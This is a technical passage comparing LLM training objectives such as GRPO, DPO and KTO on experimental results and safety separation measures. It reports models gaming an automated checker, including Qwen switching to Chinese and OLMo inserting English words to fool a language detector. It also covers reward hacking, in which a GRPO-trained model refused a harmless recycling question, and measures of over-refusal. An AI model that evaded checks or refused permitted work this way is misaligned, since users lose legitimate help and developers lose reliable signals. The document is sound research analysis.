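*RePO* (2025) points out that if all eight replies are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The same happens if all eight are correct. DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, discards both kinds of group. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time. A likelihood-based loss would still lower the probability of all eight wrong replies, so GRPO leaves some of the information in binary labels unused. But the model gets new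 attempts whenever the prompt comes up again, and one of those may succeed.

### Why penalising new replies is safer

Negative training on stored replies can wreck a model because it keeps pushing down the probability of a bad reply that the model has almost stopped writing. Training on new replies pushes that probability down only when the model writes the bad reply. For a one-token reply with probability p, each push still has a strength of 1 − p, but the model samples the reply only with probability p. The average push is therefore p(1 − p), which fades as the reply becomes rare, much as the push from the unlikelihood loss does.

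| Probability of the bad reply | Push each time a stored copy comes up | Average push per new sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Stopping early or adding a KL penalty makes it safer to penalise stored replies, but *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that these fixes work by partly or fully ignoring the wrong replies.

Many training systems fall between the two cases. Some computers write replies while others update the model, so the replies are slightly out of date when training uses them. *ASymPO* (2026) warns that an old wrong reply can dominate a simple loss and cause collapse if the model has since become much less likely to write it.

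When the model trains on new replies, subtracting the group's average reduces the noise in each update without changing the update's average direction, but on stored replies it changes what the model learns. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that shifting the average by a constant can amount to adding some ordinary fine-tuning on the stored replies.

Labelling new replies also helps when penalising one wrong answer makes another more likely. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, penalising "Sydney" made "Melbourne" the most likely answer. Training only on stored replies doesn't correct this if none of them contains "Melbourne". If the model writes new replies, it soon answers "Melbourne", the checker marks that wrong, and training penalises it too. The table assumes that each penalty changes only the logit of the wrong answer being penalised.

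| First token | Before | "Sydney" removed | "Melbourne" also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Melbourne | 0.30 | 0.75 | about 0 |
| Canberra | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Perth | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The right answer becomes the most likely one here because the model already gave it a fairly high probability. If "Canberra" had started at one in a million, the probability would have shifted to many wrong answers before reaching it.

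Pairwise losses also benefit from new replies. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared DPO and GRPO on tasks with and without a checker. With new replies, the two methods performed about equally well and both clearly beat DPO on stored replies, so in these experiments the age of the replies mattered more than the choice between the two losses. DPO came close to these results even when the model that wrote the replies was updated only occasionally.

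### Training on only correct or only wrong replies

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits the RLVR objective into two parts. Positive sample reinforcement raises the probability of correct replies, and negative sample reinforcement lowers the probability of wrong ones. The probabilities of all correct and all wrong replies add up to 1, so the two parts push the model in the same direction when averaged over everything it might write. But each training step uses only a few samples, so the updates from the two parts differ in practice.

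Suppose a problem has two correct solutions and one common mistake. The table treats each solution as one token and shows the effect of a single step with a learning rate of 1.

| | Solution A | Solution B | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| After sampling A and raising it | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| After sampling the mistake and lowering it | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Raising the probability of solution A makes the model more accurate but makes solution B, which is also correct, less likely. Lowering the probability of the mistake makes both solutions more likely. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Plyusov and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO can also make correct replies it doesn't sample less likely, even while the total probability of correct replies rises.

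Zhu and colleagues measured both accuracy and variety with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that always uses the same method may do well on one attempt but gain little from 255 more. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on a broad set of competition problems (MATH) and the harder AIME 2025.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
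|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Correct replies only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong replies only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, correct ones weighted 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

On MATH, the model trained only on its mistakes scored within a point of GRPO and PPO on the first attempt, and kept the original model's full success rate over 256 attempts. Training only on correct replies lowered that rate by almost six points. The AIME results suggest the same pattern but are less certain, because the test has only 30 problems and each one changes the score by 3.3 points.

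The original model could already solve 96.9% of the MATH problems given enough attempts. Penalising its mistakes made these solutions easier to reach, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that doing so refines existing knowledge more than it adds new behaviour. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps on wrong replies alone, but keeping correct replies in the loss at a tenth of their usual weight prevented this.

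### Results on other models

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models, with DAPO as the method that uses both kinds of reply.

| Model | Correct replies only | Wrong replies only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse |
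| Qwen3-8B-Base | Learned to guess answers without reasoning | No steady progress, some garbled text |

Both teams found that training on correct replies reduces the variety of what a model writes, while training on wrong ones preserves it. Tang and colleagues measured variety partly by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options. Entropy fell quickly and replies became shorter when the model trained only on correct replies, whereas entropy stayed higher and replies grew longer when it trained only on wrong ones.

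The two teams disagree about whether training on wrong replies alone is enough. Tang and colleagues found that even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model both teams used, this only matched DAPO over 32 attempts. That model was pretrained on a lot of mathematical reasoning, so its next most likely alternative to a mistake was often sensible. Qwen3-8B-Base seems to have had worse alternatives, and the probability taken from its mistakes eventually went to irrelevant tokens.

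The two studies again agree on how to mix correct and wrong replies. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tang and colleagues got their best validation results when correct replies had half the weight of wrong ones. They also tested Zhu and colleagues' mixture, which beat DAPO by about one point on average with each of the three models. Tang and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they reported, so the absolute scores are probably a little high.

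Penalising a whole reply can still do damage, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps. *ResRL* (2026) argues that both GRPO and training on wrong replies penalise valid tokens that also appear in correct solutions. GRPO is partly protected because the advantages in the group of eight add up to zero, so if all eight replies open with the same words, the upward and downward pushes on those words cancel. If training uses only the wrong replies, nothing cancels the downward push. That push is weak for words the model was almost certain to write, but not for less predictable ones.

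### f-GRPO

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, apply losses like those of KTO and BCO to new replies. Their method, f-GRPO, computes advantages as GRPO does, then treats replies with above-average rewards as good and the rest as bad. It passes each reply's implied reward through a curve that rises for good replies and falls for bad ones. The developer sets the curve by picking one of six measures of the distance between two distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives BCO's cross-entropy curve without the shift, and total variation gives KTO's curve with z₀ fixed at 0.

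The method multiplies each reply's term by its advantage and by a second weight that corrects for how likely the model was to write that reply. The log-probabilities of long replies can differ by tens, so the correction as defined in the formula can put almost all the weight on the least likely reply in the group.

In theory, the best policy under GRPO multiplies each reply's reference probability by e^(advantage/β), so below-average replies keep some probability. With most of the six curves, the best policy under f-GRPO gives them zero probability. This difference hardly matters for answers that are simply right or wrong. A correct reply's advantage is always at least 2 higher than a wrong reply's. With β at 0.1, as in these experiments, GRPO's best policy therefore multiplies the odds of a correct reply over a wrong one by at least 485 million. The difference could matter more for graded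 rewards, where many replies are close to the average.

The gains from f-GRPO over GRPO in mathematics were small but fairly consistent. Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three datasets, using groups of four replies, and ranked the methods on five tests. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, versions of f-GRPO had a better average rank than GRPO in 30 of 36 comparisons. For the smaller model trained on the LIMR dataset, accuracy on MATH500 was 60.6% with GRPO and between 61.2% and 61.9% with f-GRPO.

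### When the checker makes mistakes

A checker that tests only the final answer will reward replies that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. In *ContextRL* (2026), which trained a model that also takes images as input, about 8.9% of the replies did this. Training on replies marked correct then reinforces the faulty reasoning, which may be how Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess.

The pattern of a checker's errors matters more than their number. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a checker that rejected every answer written in English. Almost all correct answers failed at first, but training recovered once the models learned to get around the rule. A Qwen model switched to Chinese, and an OLMo model inserted repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. If the checker had rejected every answer in some subject, every advantage there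 would have been zero and the model could have learned nothing about that subject.

A wrong answer that the checker accepts is more dangerous if it passes on many prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) explains that rewarding a wrong answer on one prompt makes the model more likely to give it on others. If the checker rejects it there, GRPO penalises it and the error tends to die out, but if the checker accepts it widely, the error spreads.

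Bad labels can also be easy to learn when they match the model's own habits. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced the correct answers in a dataset with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. The model's average reward was 149% higher than with the correct answers, because it already tended to write the wrong ones. Its real accuracy fell, and its replies quickly lost variety.

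### Tasks without a checker

No program can decide whether a poem is good or a piece of advice is wise. People can't label new replies fast enough, since each training step with 500 prompts and eight replies per prompt would need 4,000 judgements. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks usually cover only one reply per prompt, so they don't provide a group of labelled replies to the same prompt. Developers therefore use a reward model to score the new replies, but lose two advantages of RLVR.

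The first is a reliable distinction between good and bad. With a checker, a correct reply never has a negative advantage, however good the rest of the group is. Zhu and colleagues point out that with a reward model, the same reply can have a positive or a negative advantage depending on what it is compared with. In the example from the section on scorers, both replies to prompt A were acceptable and neither reply to prompt B was. In groups of two, GRPO gives the better reply to each prompt an advantage of 1 and the other −1. It therefore penalises an acceptable reply to A and reinforces an unacceptable one to B, even if every score is accurate.

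Some of the findings about good and bad replies may still apply to open-ended question answering, which *EAPO* (2026) studied using the average reward as the dividing line between the two. Training on only one kind of reply again hurt performance. When the weight on each kind was varied from 0.05 to 5, the weight on below-average replies affected the final reward much more than the weight on above-average ones. *EAPO* suggests this is because good replies can cover only a few of the many possible ways to answer. However, the reward measures quality only as accurately as the scorer judges it.

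Labelling new replies during training also removes protection against reward hacking, where a model learns to give replies that score well without being good. Haldar and colleagues saw this in safety training that used a small reward model trained on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. After GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model refused to explain how recycling could reduce a person's carbon footprint. It scored 2.5% for following instructions, compared with about 35% after DPO on stored pairs. It also failed at safety, with 97–98% of harmful requests in two attack tests counted as successful. A model that refused everything should have done well on those tests, so either this one didn't refuse consistently or the tests didn't recognise its refusals.

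The proposed remedy is a hybrid loss that gives equal weight to f-GRPO on new replies and a similar loss on stored preference data. The model trained with this hybrid loss answered the recycling question and still refused to generate fake credit card numbers. The table gives a combined score for safety and general ability, out of 100. For every method except GRPO, this score is averaged over the six versions of the loss.

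| Training | 7B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, new replies only | 38.2 | 16.8 |
| f-GRPO, new replies only | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Stored preferences only | 58.3 | 48.4 |
| Hybrid | 59.9 | 47.2 |

The hybrid did far better than either method that relied on the reward model alone, but training on stored preferences alone did about as well as the hybrid. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the stored data. Adding new replies raised the larger model's score by 1.6 points and lowered the smaller model's by 1.2, and the effect varied between versions of the loss. For the larger model, the hybrid beat training on stored preferences alone in four of the six versions. The largest gain was from 58.5 to 64.3, and the largest drop was from 66.1 to 62.3.

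## Comparisons of the objectives on the same data

Researchers can compare DPO with KTO and BCO on the same replies by training DPO on preference pairs and splitting those pairs into single labels for the other two. Theory gives little guidance about which loss will perform best. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that in learning to rank, the field behind search engines, pairwise objectives often rank items more robustly than objectives that treat each item separately, but that researchers are still investigating why, and whether this applies to language models. Experimental results conflict, partly because teams set up their training differently.

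### KTO's first results

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter chat model for one pass through UltraFeedback. One run used DPO on the pairs, another used KTO on the same replies, each labeled individually, and a third used KTO on only one of the two replies to each prompt. MMLU tests general knowledge and HumanEval tests programming.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | HumanEval |
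|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO, one reply per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |

KTO scored much higher than DPO on school mathematics (GSM8K) and reasoning, and about the same on the other two tests. Every GSM8K score in this experiment is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 problems. The difference between two scores would then have a standard error of about 5 points, so KTO's lead of 13.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for the one-reply version, which led by 10 points, is weaker. DPO changed none of the four scores by more than about two points, so the gap may partly reflect a weak DPO run.

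KTO with one reply per prompt also did well on OpenAssistant, a public dataset with several replies to many prompts. GPT-4 compared each trained Mistral-7B model's replies with the dataset's own good replies. The model won 60.0% of the time after DPO, 65.2% after KTO on all replies and 63.1% after KTO on one reply per prompt, which used 72% less data. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so the one-reply version was competitive with DPO but not clearly better.

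KTO beat DPO with only a tenth of the good replies, but this is weaker evidence because the test used Llama-7B. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that preference training added almost nothing to plain fine-tuning in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

To compare model sizes, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models on a mixture of three preference datasets and again used GPT-4 as the judge. KTO and DPO did not differ significantly on the four Pythia models, which have 1.4 to 12 billion parameters. On Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO beat DPO when the models had not been fine-tuned first, and the gap was significant at 7 and 30 billion. When the models had been fine-tuned first, the two methods did about equally well. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity for the difference to appear, but parameter count alone can't explain it,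 because the largest Pythia model is bigger than the smallest Llama.

Results on the same models suggested that binary labels could be enough. A simplified form of PPO, which used stored replies and a reward of +1 for good and −1 for bad, matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B. Control-token training, which also needs only binary labels, did no better than DPO at any size and did significantly worse on models with at least 13 billion parameters.

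### A second team finds DPO ahead

Jung and colleagues got a less favourable result for KTO later that year. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and on Anthropic-HH, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged the replies. On Anthropic-HH, KTO raised the win rate only about half as much as DPO.

BCO's classifier loss with the reward shift roughly matched DPO. It did better than DPO with StableLM on Anthropic-HH and with Mistral on UltraFeedback. The good and bad replies came from the same prompts here, so BCO's reweighting of prompts had no role.

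The two teams disagree less than it seems. Jung and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the preferred replies before using KTO or DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found no clear win-rate advantage for KTO after such fine-tuning. KTO's significant leads came from models that had not been fine-tuned this way.

The choice of dataset probably matters too. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) split preference pairs into replies labeled good or bad and compared KTO with a similar loss that fixes the reference point at zero. Each dataset had a clear winner, but neither loss won on all of them, so a result on UltraFeedback alone is a poor guide to other data. KTO sometimes took 60% longer to train because it had to estimate the reference point.

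### Code and web search

Later comparisons include tasks where the answer is easier to check. For code, Nechnech and colleagues used KTO to train on programs labelled as passing or failing, and DPO to train on pairs of passing and failing programs from the same pool. KTO scored higher on five of seven measures, but the differences ranged only from 0.4 points in DPO's favour to 1.2 in KTO's. In another experiment, they repeated KTO training with three random seeds, and the scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 points. Most of the differences between KTO and DPO could therefore be noise.

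KTO had a larger lead in web search. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (*Bathys*, 2026) trained models with 9 and 27 billion parameters to answer questions through long chains of searches. They labelled a whole chain good if it was complete and its evidence supported the answer. Bad chains included those with wrong answers, timeouts or unnecessary searches. KTO used these labels directly, and DPO used pairs from the same pool. They tested the models on a fixed set of 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online.

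| Training | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 53.5% | 65.0% |
| DPO | 49.5% | 63.5% |
| KTO | 57.0% | 66.5% |

KTO beat DPO by 15 questions with the smaller model and by 6 with the larger one. If the KTO and DPO scores were independent, each gap would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so neither lead is conclusive. But the KTO and DPO models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could be more precise. Chen and colleagues warn that the scores don't establish statistical significance, and that they compared two training recipes rather than isolating the effect of the loss.

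KTO also increased timeouts, from 9.5% to 20.0% with the smaller model and from 15.5% to 26.0% with the larger one, although the training data labelled timeouts as bad. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to self-checking by the models. A later stage of reinforcement learning on new searches brought timeouts below 5% for both models.

### Summaries and advice on new topics

DPO did better than KTO at summarising text. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested the models on Reddit posts and news articles. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each summary with one written by a person.

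The table shows win rates for Llama-3.1-8B, first on Reddit posts and then on news. For the last row, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote news summaries for fine-tuning. The preference pairs also came from news, with the larger model's summary always preferred to the human one.

| Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuning only | Then DPO | Then KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 / 16.0 | 85.2 / 38.3 | 79.0 / 41.0 |
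| Reddit | 59.6 / 36.1 | 89.9 / 58.1 | 81.1 / 51.1 |
| Reddit and news | 61.6 / 57.3 | 87.7 / 68.5 | 60.9 / 55.4 |
| News | 66.2 / 54.9 | 67.8 / 56.8 | 65.1 / 56.4 |
| Larger model's news summaries | 95.7 / 83.4 | 95.8 / 78.5 | 95.4 / 83.0 |

DPO had the higher win rate on Reddit posts in all five rows, by as much as 27 points, and on news in three of them. But the choice of data mattered more than the choice of loss. Plain fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries gave the best result on news. Adding KTO barely changed it, and adding DPO lowered it by about five points. With only a tenth of the larger model's summaries, the win rates on news were 83.7% after fine-tuning alone, 84.4% after KTO and 77.1% after DPO.

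Karouzos and colleagues also trained models on answers from a forum for engineers and tested them on cooking questions. On the engineering questions, KTO led in four of five setups with Llama, and DPO led in three of five with OLMo-3-7B. No lead exceeded four points, so DPO's large advantage in summaries did not extend to advice.

### Data without natural pairs

KTO and BCO should be most useful when the data contains no pairs, but they are then hard to compare directly with DPO. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which fills in masked words throughout a reply instead of writing from left to right. Nobody can compute the exact log-probability of a reply under such a model, so they used an estimate of a lower bound on it.

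The KTO-trained model beat the original in 65.9% of comparisons on a 14,000-example dataset made for KTO, and in 62.3% on UltraFeedback. LLaDA-1.5, which was trained from the same starting model with a DPO-style loss, scored 57.2% and 60.3%. These results favour KTO less than they seem to, because LLaDA-1.5 learned from about 350,000 pairs from other sources, while the KTO models trained on data similar to the test. A fair comparison would train a model with each loss on the same examples.

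The experiment does support using a moving reference point. Jindal and colleagues replaced KTO's estimate with the batch's average implied reward, which resembles BCO's shift and can fall below zero. Across three settings, this raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 points compared with using no reference point. After training on UltraFeedback, the model also improved from 79.5% to 82.8% on GSM8K, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 0.75 points.

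Personalisation gave the opposite result. Ma and colleagues adapted Mistral-7B to individual writers, treating each writer's own texts as good and other people's as bad. The table shows ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the person actually wrote.

| Task | Fine-tuned on own texts | KTO | BCO | DPO | Corrected BCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.392 | 0.398 |
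| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.353 |
| Topic posts | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| Headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.205 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.519 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO did worse than fine-tuning on the person's own texts, and DPO did better. But DPO had more suitable bad examples, the model's own attempts at the same prompts, whereas KTO and BCO had to penalise other people's writing. Adding Ma and colleagues' correction for what the writers have in common (last column) beat DPO on all five tasks. The problem was therefore mainly treating other people's texts as bad, and binary labels could still work well.

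### Learning rates

Comparing losses at the same learning rate can be unfair. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs 2 to 10 times DPO's rate. At the start of training, KTO's gradient on each reply is half the size of DPO's. This is probably not the whole reason KTO needs a higher rate, because common optimisers rescale gradients, which cancels much of the difference.

Few teams followed this advice. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), a study of what models learn from preference pairs, used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ for both losses, a hundredth of the starting rate Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO.

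| Study | DPO rate | KTO rate | KTO rate divided by DPO rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| *Decomposing the Delta* | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| Nechnech and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| Karouzos and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 |

The learning rates differ most in the summary experiment, where DPO's is 12.5 times KTO's. This could explain why KTO hardly changed the model after fine-tuning on Reddit and news together, while DPO raised its win rate on Reddit posts by 26 points. It could also explain why DPO's gains on Reddit were often much larger than those on news, since a high learning rate makes it easier to overfit. But KTO gained more than 20 points after fine-tuning on Reddit alone, so its learning rate was not always too low to have an effect.

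Differences in learning rate don't explain all the results. Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default rate for both losses in their original comparison, and KTO still performed better. Chen and colleagues also used equal rates and got the same result. When Nechnech and colleagues trained with KTO at twice DPO's rate, the two losses performed almost equally well.

Sensitivity to the learning rate may also depend on the reference point. In Jindal and colleagues' experiments with β at 0.2, the win rate with a reference point was 64.7% at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and 64.8% at five times that rate. Without a reference point, it fell from 57.4% to 55.5% at the higher learning rate.

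### Pairs, replies and updates

If a batch holds 32 pairs for DPO but 32 single replies for KTO, KTO makes twice as many updates in one pass through the same data. Doubling the batch size for KTO would remove this difference, but each KTO update would then average over more replies.

In the one-reply experiment, KTO had as many examples as DPO had pairs and trained on only half the replies. It still scored 50.0 on GSM8K, compared with 40.0 for DPO, so extra updates can't explain all of its lead.

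The search experiment didn't balance the data in this way. KTO had 10,672 labelled search chains and DPO had 7,080 pairs. Both used a batch size of 16. If that means 16 pairs for DPO, one pass through the data took 667 updates for KTO and about 443 for DPO. But DPO processed more text per pass, since its pairs contained 14,160 chains, counting repeats. Either difference could have affected the result.

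### Earlier fine-tuning and reply length

DPO seems to depend more on earlier fine-tuning than KTO does. When Ethayarajh and colleagues skipped that step, their DPO models wrote much longer replies, rambled and invented whole conversations. The KTO models' replies stayed about the same length on average. This difference may explain much of KTO's advantage on the larger Llama models, and it matters less to a developer who will fine-tune first.

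The summary experiment did not repeat this pattern. Without earlier fine-tuning, DPO still beat KTO on Reddit posts, by 85.2% to 79.0%. But DPO's win rate on Reddit posts depended heavily on the type of fine-tuning. It was 67.8% after fine-tuning on news, and 91.9% when Karouzos and colleagues added a round of fine-tuning on Reddit before DPO. This 24-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between DPO and KTO, so a comparison after only one kind of fine-tuning can easily mislead.

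### Judges and authors

Many of these results use a language model as the judge. The choice of judge may matter little when the differences are large. When Jindal and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a second OpenAI model, the win rate changed from 65.9% to 63.8% on one dataset and by less than 0.1 points on the other. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, GPT-5-nano's judgments matched people's on 62–80% of the answers to forum questions, similar to the 69–77% agreement between people.

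Judges can still miss the same flaw. In one of Karouzos and colleagues' tests, a model trained with DPO on the larger model's summaries used a single template, opening with "The article discusses", for about 10% of its news summaries, compared with about 0.2% of human summaries. Each summary was fluent, so a judge that saw one at a time could not notice the repetition. Every training pair also ranked the larger model's summary above a human one, and the test measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's summary to a human one. High win rates in that test may therefore partly reflect a preference for AI-written summaries in both the training pairs and the judge.

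Results can also depend on who judges the replies and what instructions the judge receives. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to consider whether answers to cooking questions suited a cooking forum, the win rate of the DPO model trained on engineering answers fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO's lead over DPO was larger when people judged the replies than when GPT-4 did.

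Researchers testing their own method may spend more effort on getting it to work than on the methods they compare it with. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced KTO and found that it outperformed DPO, Jung and colleagues introduced BCO and found that it outperformed KTO, and Ma and colleagues found that their corrected loss outperformed both. Nechnech and colleagues used KTO and DPO only as baselines for their own method, and Karouzos and colleagues proposed no new loss. Neither team found a consistent advantage for KTO over DPO.

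### Results by condition

| Study and task | Models and earlier fine-tuning | Result | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 7B, fine-tuned | KTO 53.5, DPO 40.0 on GSM8K | DPO barely changed the model |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues, mixed preferences | Llama 7B–30B, not fine-tuned | KTO ahead, significantly at 7B and 30B | DPO's replies became much longer |
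| Ethayarajh and colleagues, mixed preferences | 1.4B–30B, fine-tuned | KTO and DPO about equal | DPO's default learning rate for both |
| Jung and colleagues, Anthropic-HH | 1.6B and 7B, fine-tuned | KTO gained about half as much as DPO; shifted classifier about equal to DPO | Equal learning rates |
| Nechnech and colleagues, code | Same candidate programs for both losses | KTO and DPO within 1.2 points | Differences close to random variation |
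| Chen and colleagues, web search | 9B and 27B, fine-tuned | KTO ahead of DPO by 7.5 and 3 points | 200 questions; different numbers of examples |
| Karouzos and colleagues, summaries | Llama 8B, five setups | DPO ahead on Reddit in all five and on news in three | DPO's learning rate 12.5 times KTO's |
| Karouzos and colleagues, engineering advice | 7B and 8B, five setups each | No consistent winner; gaps below 4 points | DPO's learning rate 12.5 times KTO's |
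| Jindal and colleagues, general chat | 8B diffusion model, fine-tuned | KTO beat the starting model in 62–66% of comparisons | No DPO run on the same data |
| Ma and colleagues, personal writing | 7B, fine-tuned | DPO ahead of plain fine-tuning; KTO and BCO behind it | Different bad examples for DPO |

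## Testing whether the model separates acceptable from unacceptable replies

Benchmark scores and win rates show whether training has improved a model overall, but not whether the model can tell an acceptable reply from an unacceptable one. That ability matters most when the bad replies are dangerous. Researchers use "separation" for at least four different measurements, and training can improve one while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

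| Measurement | How to take it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Margins on new replies | Compute implied rewards for labelled replies kept out of training | Whether the model actually writes the good replies |
| Generated replies | Sample replies and have people or a classifier judge them | Rare failures |
| Refusal rates | Count refusals of harmful requests and of harmless ones | The quality of the answers |
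| Distance between internal states | Compare the model's internal vectors for safe and harmful prompts | What the model does with the difference |

### Margins on new replies

A developer can hold some labelled pairs out of training, compute the margin on each and count how often it is positive. Margins on the training pairs are poor evidence that the model can separate new replies, because it can fit those pairs without learning anything general. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, report severe overfitting in safety training. They attribute it to the model understanding one reply in a pair better than the other, and their version of DPO compensates by adjusting how strongly each reply affects training.

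A model can have a positive margin on every new pair and still not recognise unacceptable replies. In the example from the earlier sections, both replies to prompt A are acceptable and both replies to prompt B are unacceptable. The policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective gives the better reply to each prompt an implied reward of 0.07 and the worse one −0.93, so its accuracy on pairs is 100%. But when each acceptable reply is compared with each unacceptable one, the acceptable reply scores higher in one of the four comparisons, lower in another, and ties in two.

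The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random acceptable reply scores higher than a random unacceptable one, counting ties as half. In this example the AUC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing at random. To measure it, a developer needs test replies labeled acceptable or unacceptable, even if the training data consisted only of pairs.

The bad reply can also remain more likely than the good one when the margin is positive, because the margin measures only the change from the reference model. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) prove that the best policy under the losses they study for ranked lists of replies never gives a better reply a lower implied reward than a worse one. But the replies' probabilities are guaranteed to follow the same order only if β is small enough to overcome the reference model's preferences.

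Likelihood displacement can cause a similar mismatch, as in the experiment where training with DPO on pairs of refusals made models refuse less. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse DPO's gradients and conclude that its loss is not well suited to learning refusals. They split the objective in two and use one part to make refusals robust.

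### Generated replies

Sampling replies and judging them tests what users will see, but it easily misses rare failures. If none of 200 sampled replies is unsafe, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Drawing more samples per prompt makes rare failures easier to find. If a model answers a particular prompt unsafely 5% of the time, one sample has a 5% chance of showing the problem, and 20 samples have a 64% chance.

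Unlike a margin, the share of unsafe replies also depends on how strict the judge is.

### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

A model that refuses everything writes no harmful replies, but it doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Developers therefore need to measure how often a model refuses each kind. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. The XSTest benchmark measures it with 250 safe prompts, some of which look dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. The benchmark also has 200 unsafe prompts.

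A simple measure of separation is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the over-refusal rate, which is the refusal rate on harmless requests. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones scores 35 points. One that refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones scores 75, although it answers four times as many harmful requests. Which model is better depends on how much harm those answers do, so developers should report both rates as well as the difference.

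### Distance between internal states

A model represents a prompt internally as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In models with safety training, the vectors for safe and harmful prompts tend to form two distinct clusters. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure the distance between these clusters and find that it is a statistically significant indicator of a model's safety.

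They use the Bhattacharyya distance, which is minus the log of a measure of overlap between two distributions. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. For two bell curves with the same spread, the formula is simple:

distance = (gap between the centres / spread)² / 8

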